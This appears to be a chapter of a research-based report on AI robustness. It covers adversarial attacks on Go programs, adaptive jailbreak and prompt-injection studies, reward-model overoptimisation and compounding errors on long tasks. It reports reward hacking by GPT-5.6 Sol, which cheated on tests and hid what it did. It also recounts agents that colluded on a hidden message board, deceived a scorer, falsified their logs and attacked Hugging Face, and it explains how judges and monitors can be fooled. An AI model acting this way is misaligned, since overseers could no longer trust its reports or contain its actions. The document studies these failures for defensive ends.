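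Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. But the program was not good at Go, and even amateurs could beat it. It won by inducing KataGo to make serious blunders, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

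KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and examining more of them made it harder to beat. But the attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun the first, training the program on positions from the known attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender trained against them. For the third, they built a strong Go program with a different network design, in case the usual design caused the weakness. The last column of the table gives results when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move.

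| Defence | Against known attacks | Games lost to a new or retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | Never lost to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | 42% |
| A different network design | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker, with less search | 78% |

Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the original one. They exploited the programs' poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring, which amateurs easily learn to handle. The programs had learned to cope with the examples in their training but not with ring-shaped groups in general. One attacker also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo and beat it in 91 per cent of games, though this attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

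The defences did make attacks harder, and training combined with search could be effective. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. However, the final attacker from the nine rounds could still win 42 per cent of games when the program searched far more positions than that.

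Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. They suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

This is strong evidence that superhuman ability doesn't make a program robust. It is weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could beat a deployed agent, because these attackers could practise without limit against a fixed copy of the program.

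### Language models and attackers who adapt

Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for somebody else. Researchers often test defences against a fixed set of known attacks. Like testing KataGo only against past opponents, this doesn't show how well a defence would hold up against new attacks.

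Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, using several automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had held attackers to success rates near zero in their original tests, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time and adapted ones more than 95 per cent. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used adapted attacks to bypass each of eight agent defences more than half the time.

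These experiments show that the earlier tests were misleading, but they don't show how hard it would be for a criminal to break each defence. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas a company can combine several.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured what attackers gain from repeated attempts. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model tries to get another to break a rule, such as keeping a password secret. The attacker sees the defender's replies and has up to 15 attempts, while the defender starts fresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

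If only the first attempt counted, attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1 per cent of those against Gemini. After up to 15 attempts, the figures were 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent, and they were still rising. (In Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, the range was slightly higher, 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.)

Repetition alone could explain some of this. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 14 per cent of the time. But learning from failure also mattered a great deal, at least in the three scenarios tested in a separate experiment. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with just as many attempts but no access to that history won none of 36.

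The defenders also differed greatly in ways the averages didn't show. In a follow-up experiment with the same attacker throughout, Opus failed to protect a password in 38 of 60 contests, and Gemini failed in 12. When the attacker instead relied on false claims of authority, Opus never gave in over 60 contests, and Gemini gave in 47 times. An attacker who can choose the scenario can therefore succeed more often than the average suggests. Jain and colleagues did not give the models real tools, so the contests tested what a model would say or decide, not how a complete agent would act.

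### Safeguards that held

Some recent results are more encouraging. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for FAR.AI, compared how well four developers' safeguards made their models refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researchers combined mostly public techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 that experts helped to design. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of these areas. They also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. For the two models that withstood the tests, the accompanying announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower limit on that cost.

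| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

All four models faced the same attacks, so they really do differ in robustness to those attacks. Two earlier models from the developers of the strongest pair, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and says that known defences could fix every weakness it found in the other two models. But newer models aren't always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological weaknesses that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many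 universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other areas.

The main reason for caution is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. The 12 defences that later failed had also looked strong against fixed attacks. Even if $14,000 were the true price, a state or a large criminal group could easily pay it, though it would deter many people who would pay $58.

Opinion among specialists may be shifting. In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the world at 20 per cent, and the chance of never solving it at 35 per cent. It counted the problem as solved if only nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, describes Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as having been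 fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse "until recently".

### When the attacker's advantage shrinks

A defender has to cover every case, while an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. Suppose the shop agent has 100 possible weak points, and its developer has an independent 99 per cent chance of closing each one. The developer will close 99 of them on average, but the chance of closing all 100 is only 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. That leaves about a 63 per cent chance that an attacker has a way in.

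But the attacker also has to find a message that fools the agent. Suppose each forged message has a 0.1 per cent chance of working. A fraudster with unlimited attempts will almost certainly succeed eventually. If the shop blocks him permanently after 15 messages, his chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. If instead each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting him caught and stopped, he has about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding first. These figures assume that he doesn't learn from his failures and can't come back under another name.

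Memory can help the defender too. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, letting the defender remember earlier attempts reduced the attacker's success rate from 57.4 to 31.5 per cent across three scenarios. Telling the defenders to prioritize the original task over later additions that contradicted it stopped attacks relying on false authority in two scenarios, but made no difference to how often the defenders gave away the password.

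Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated. If the same attacks fool all three, they still miss one in ten. An attacker who can tell which check stopped an attack may be able to defeat the checks one at a time. Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on a model's inputs, reasoning and outputs, partly so that each can catch what another misses.

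All of these measures work less well if the attacker can practise in private. When Jain and colleagues replayed sequences of messages that had already worked, the sequences worked again in 67 per cent of trials against the same model, but in only 12 per cent against a different one. An exact copy of the target is therefore especially useful, and anyone can have one if the developer publishes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). Nobody can then limit or monitor the attempts. The developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, as FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro points out. And when the pressure comes from the agent's own optimisation, there is no separate attacker to block.

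## How an agent's own optimisation finds the flaws in its instructions

A fraudster who writes to the shop agent is searching for a message that it will mishandle. The agent is searching too, for actions that score well by its instructions, and this can expose flaws in the instructions just as effectively, even if nobody intends any harm. If some actions score higher than they should, they tend to rank near the top, so a search for high scores tends to find them.

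Almost every agent works towards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, such as a reward or a test score. Cost per item was the shop owner's proxy for good buying. By giving the agent that instruction, she in effect assumed that nothing it could buy would be both very cheap and bad for the shop. An agent that checks only three wholesalers may never find such an item, but it probably will if it checks three thousand.

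### The best of a thousand deals

Suppose the agent estimates the profit on 1,000 possible deals and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is the true profit plus an error. The true profits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of £0 and a standard deviation of £100. The errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true profits.

The largest of 1,000 draws from this curve is about 3.24 on average. Each estimate combines true profit and error, which vary equally, so the estimates are more spread out than the true profits, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest estimate is therefore about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. On average, half of that is profit and half is error, so an agent that expects to make £460 will make about £230.

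| Deals compared | Estimate for the chosen deal | True profit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

An audit of randomly chosen deals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the errors average zero across all deals. They are large and positive only among the deals the agent picks.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If both averages are zero, an option with score s has an expected true value of

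s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. If the errors were twice as spread out as the true profits, only a fifth of the winning score would be real. The best of 1,000 deals would then have an estimate of about 7.2 and a true profit of about 1.4.

More searching still helps in these examples, even though the results are worse than the scores indicate. But the rule assumes that the errors are normally distributed or never exceed some small limit. Real errors can be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than in a normal distribution. For instance, a misplaced decimal point can make a £120 case of coffee appear to cost £1.20.

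Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² for any t above 1. One error in 100 then exceeds 10, and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 38, whereas the best true profit is still only about 3, so the agent usually picks the deal with the largest error. Because errors are independent of true profits, that deal is only slightly better than average. The slight advantage arises because true profit can decide the choice when the largest errors are close. The expected profit is less than 0.1, compared with 2.3 before. If the agent compares a million deals, the expected profit falls below 0.003, and almost all of the chosen deal's apparent profit is error.

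### From wasted effort to harm

In both examples, the agent does at least as well as choosing at random. But an agent can do worse than random if the highest-scoring actions are actively bad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge that has learned from short answers that longer ones are better. A model optimising for that judge's scores will write longer and longer answers, until they fall outside the range the judge learned from. This is the distribution shift described in earlier sections, except that optimisation causes it.

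Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so hard that performance on the true goal stops improving or gets worse. Gao and colleagues measured it in a common method of training language models. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels and served as the proxies.

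The researchers optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, much as the shop agent picks a deal. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the KL divergence). The gold score R, which starts at zero, followed these curves:

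- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers to reach. The score returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning follows a flatter curve and has to move the model further for the same effect, so values of d aren't comparable between methods.

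Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. They interpret α as reflecting how much of the optimisation goes into selecting noise, as with the shop's deals, and β as mostly reflecting how the proxy fails outside its training conditions. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

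Gao and colleagues also optimised a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is some evidence against the view that more capable models automatically overoptimise more. But they tested only two sizes, and they say their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that are. The gold model also leaves out the gap between what people approve and what they want. In earlier work by other researchers, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

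These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation therefore still happens when there is no explicit reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a developer can afford with more feedback. They treat the task as choosing among options with normally distributed true values, using noisy comparisons. If σ is the standard deviation of those values, they prove that the expected gain is at most

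σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. For the best of 1,000 deals, K is about 5.9, which gives a limit of 3.4, slightly above the 3.24 the agent would get with perfect estimates. When feedback is scarce, the second term sets the limit instead, and optimising beyond that limit risks making things worse.

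The limit rises slowly with more feedback. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve based on √log M accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gain they could achieve, though for the smallest proxies a curve based on log M fitted about as well. The gold model again took the place of people, and they used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers rather than retraining a language model. Still, their results suggest that the example of the deals captures much of what happens in practice.

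### Learned judges as targets

Reward models are neural networks, so they presumably have the weaknesses that attackers find in other networks. They have, for example, given high scores to gibberish. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* extends this concern to the helper systems that judge, train or inspect a powerful AI in many plans for making it safe. If training rewards the main system for a high score from a helper, that system can earn the reward by fooling the helper. It need not be more sophisticated than the helper to do this, because very simple search methods can find a network's weak points. In the Go experiments, an attacker that started from random play was winning decisively after 0.3 per cent as much training time as its target.

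The risk depends on how developers use the helper. In the essay's judgement, it is high when the helper's verdict is the training reward, including in schemes where AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. It is low to medium when the main system only imitates human examples, or when the helper inspects a finished system and its verdict doesn't feed back into training. But a final inspection can also become a training signal. If a very expensive model fails, its developers will probably adjust the training and test it again, and each repeat is another chance to produce a model that fools the inspector.

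FAR.AI proposes to make the overall plan tolerate flawed helpers, in addition to making the helpers more robust:

- Keep the main system from querying inspection tools, and keep their results out of its training.
- Use several helpers that work in different ways, so that at least one is likely to raise the alarm.
- Start by imitating people and then optimise only a limited amount.
- From time to time, return the main system to an earlier version and continue training with the latest judge. The judge then has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick, which is easier than never being fooled.

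All of these have drawbacks or gaps. Imitation alone limits a system to roughly human performance, and an input that fools one network often fools another. The essay also argues, more hopefully, that a flawed judge may be good enough if its flaws are minor. Suppose a reward model gives a self-driving car 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block whenever it passes certain stickers, and −10 for crashing. The car may waste time going in circles, but crashing would still lower its score. Designers would therefore need the judge to be robust about disasters most of all, though an opponent or a strong optimiser would still search for the exceptions.

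### When cheating spoils the measurement

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend. It can make an agent's abilities hard to measure, as the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the tests, found answers it wasn't supposed to see, and tried to conceal what it had done.

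METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 tasks and normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Under that rule, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time was 11.3 hours. If cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The lower figure could be too low, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. The higher figure includes credit for work the model never did. METR considers neither figure reliable. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication because METR had received sensitive information.

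The same model had withstood all 1,500 jailbreaks in the tests by Timm and colleagues. A model can therefore be good at refusing harmful requests from outsiders and still exploit flaws in its own task.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack and prove that it works by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in supposedly isolated environments with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The main model in the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

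According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to have no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into parts of its working systems between 11 and 13 July.

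The trouble usually began with tasks that had no solution. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is an extreme version of the choice among deals, because when no honest action can succeed, an agent can score highly only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

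Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce the right flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flags, so they could have submitted them straight away. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way, so they tried to deceive it. This did far more damage than submitting the flags would have done. Some agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained small falsifications.

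The two investigations differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many already had good reason to think their own task was impossible. Both accounts involve reward hacking, but METR's suggests that removing leaked answers wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack.

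Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in order to get information for the others, so maximising their own scores doesn't fully explain what happened. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. METR found from the agents' written reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

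OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also become more common in one of those runs. OpenAI also found that agents had learned during training to use improvised channels, and suspects that this developed from legitimate practice at working together.

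Both accounts have limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse them. They couldn't run the main model, and its training was outside their remit, so the evidence on training comes from OpenAI alone. Neither investigation shows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many runs they came from.

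### How far better feedback helps

Many classic examples of reward hacking involve agents with no understanding of what their designers wanted. Language models usually have some, so one might expect the problem to shrink as they improve. Developers can also collect new feedback when a model begins to exploit the old feedback. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of training in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model. If their reinforcement-learning curve applies equally in every round and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The peak is then k times as high and k times as far from the starting point. They caution that these gains can't continue indefinitely as the rounds get shorter, and fresh feedback doesn't reduce the losses from ordinary noise.

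The Hugging Face incident is evidence that understanding isn't enough, since the agents knew they were exceeding their task. But it also led to some encouraging measurements. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of that in the research set-up. In other preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

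These are OpenAI's own figures, from tests it designed after the event. The good results from monitoring may also depend on how OpenAI trains its models. METR found that agents tried to falsify their actions but not their reasoning, and suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning. That would fit FAR.AI's advice to keep inspection tools out of training. OpenAI now plans to make wider use of reward models that penalise misbehaviour during training. This may well reduce misbehaviour, but it also makes those reward models targets for optimisation.

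Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when developers run very many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July experiments. If one run in 20 went out of bounds in the research set-up (a made-up figure), a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000, or ten in every 20,000 runs. A single agent started the main message board, and hundreds more joined it. The length of each run also matters, because OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

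## How small errors add up over long tasks

A longer task also gives an agent more chances to make honest mistakes. Suppose the shop agent has to restock for Christmas, a job of 100 steps such as reading a price list or placing an order. Suppose also that it gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are unrelated to one another, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of getting n steps right in a row is then p^n, which for this job is p^100.

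If restocking a shop takes 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it restocks the shop correctly only about 37 per cent of the time, because 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Someone who watched only a few steps would struggle to tell these two agents apart. To succeed 99 per cent of the time over 1,000 steps, an agent could make only about one mistake in every 100,000 steps, because 0.99999^1000 ≈ 0.99.

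Early agents seemed to fit this model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that they often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out individual actions. But the model assumes that all steps are equally hard, that mistakes are unrelated, and that mistakes can't be corrected. Each of these assumptions may be wrong.

### An agent's half-life

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, but METR's time horizons offer a way to test the model. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the chance of success on this curve is 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it is 80 per cent. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning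 or cybersecurity.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple rule roughly explained METR's early results. An agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard, so Ord's rule is a constant-hazard model. It is the step model again, with minutes instead of steps. Success halves at regular intervals, as radioactive material does, and the 50 per cent horizon T is the agent's half-life:

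chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T).

Setting this equal to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent one. For 99 per cent, the ratio is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent with a two-hour half-life could therefore achieve 99 per cent success only on tasks of up to about 1 minute 44 seconds.

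Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task just by working for two days. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25 per cent chance of getting both days right. This matters when the job depends on both days' work. METR counts 1,000 separate hour-long maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and a mistake in one wouldn't affect the others.

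The table compares the prediction with pairs of horizons for five models. The first pair comes from Ord. The next two are METR's figures, as given by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The last two are also METR's, which tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the original set of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on a later, larger set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80% horizon published | Published 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
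|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | At most 0.19 |

The published 80 per cent horizon is below the prediction in every case. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is less than a third of the predicted value.

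### Why the half-life is too optimistic about short tasks

Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which is more flexible and gives the chance of success as 0.5^((t/T)^k). The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, in which case an agent that gets through the beginning is less likely to fail later. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

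With this curve, the 80 per cent horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50 per cent horizon. The ratio is 0.28 if k is 0.9 and 0.15 if k is 0.6, and the first three models in the table fall within that range. Claude Opus 4.5 would need a k of about 0.48. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his original model was probably wrong. He had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of humans, because its 80 per cent result was unremarkable for a model with such a long 50 per cent horizon. But Hamilton's estimate of its k was close to those for other models, which Ord says puzzles him.

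A falling hazard also means that agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts. The next table shows this for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours. It includes METR's curve, the log-logistic, in which the odds of failure rise by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which makes that factor about 1.8.

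| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 min | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 18 min | 6 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic with slope 0.6 | 24 min | 36 seconds | 23% |

Hamilton couldn't tell whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is right, because each fitted seven language models better than the other did. The curves nearly agree in the middle, where most of the data are, but disagree at the ends. Using Hamilton's fits, Ord estimates that their 99 per cent horizons differ by a factor of 20, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

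The 80 per cent figures are uncertain too. METR reads them off the same fitted curve as the 50 per cent figures rather than measuring them separately. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 always gives a ratio of 0.20, so part of the shortfall in the first table may come from METR's choice of curve.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The first four models' 80 per cent horizons all lie in this range, so a slight change in an agent's success rate could move its horizon by many minutes.

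The problem with the longest tasks is a lack of data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, including the 50 per cent figure for Mythos Preview. How cheating is treated can matter even more, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

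The evidence against an exact half-life is fairly good, but it doesn't establish which model should replace the half-life. The 80 per cent horizon is probably closer to a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon than to a third. The 99 per cent horizon could be a hundredth or a thousandth of the 50 per cent horizon.

### Longer and messier work

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer and more open-ended work. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to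 design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Small errors may have little to do with a failure like that, because an agent that can't recognise a good design would fail even if it carried out a bad one without mistakes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides another test of the curves, with estimates for research tasks inside the company. From March to October, the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate equal to the square of the rate on the shorter tasks, which is 5 per cent in March and 21 per cent in October. The Weibull with k = 0.6 comes much closer, with 11 and 31 per cent.

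This is only a rough test, because the two groups may contain different kinds of work, and success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's data predict. In METR's original data, the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50 per cent horizon every 212, so Marcus overstates his case in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when he says that a graph of 50 per cent success doesn't address reliability at all. If developers halve the hazard at every stage of a task, the horizon doubles at every success rate, whatever the shape of the curve.

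But high reliability still arrives much later. Suppose horizons keep doubling every four months and the shape of the curve stays the same. With a constant hazard, the 99 per cent horizon would reach today's 50 per cent horizon after about two years. With a Weibull curve and a k of 0.6, it would take nearly three and a half years.

### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

A time horizon combines everything that can make an agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues instead tried to separate reliability from ability in the tests described earlier. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistance test, and 26 from τ-bench, a customer service test. The τ-bench set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24. Each agent attempted every task five times.

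Accuracy rose a good deal from the oldest models to the newest, but overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are when it repeats a task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

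Suppose two agents each get 80 per cent of the shop's invoices right. The first has an 80 per cent chance of getting any given invoice right, so it scores 0.36. Over five attempts at the same invoice, it has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of being right at least once, but only a 33 per cent chance of being right every time. The second always gets the same 80 per cent of invoices right and the rest wrong, so it scores 1. Trying again would help the first agent if someone could recognise the right answer. The second would repeat its mistakes, but the owner could learn which invoices to handle herself.

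This kind of consistency was low in all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, so some of the variation came from other causes, such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

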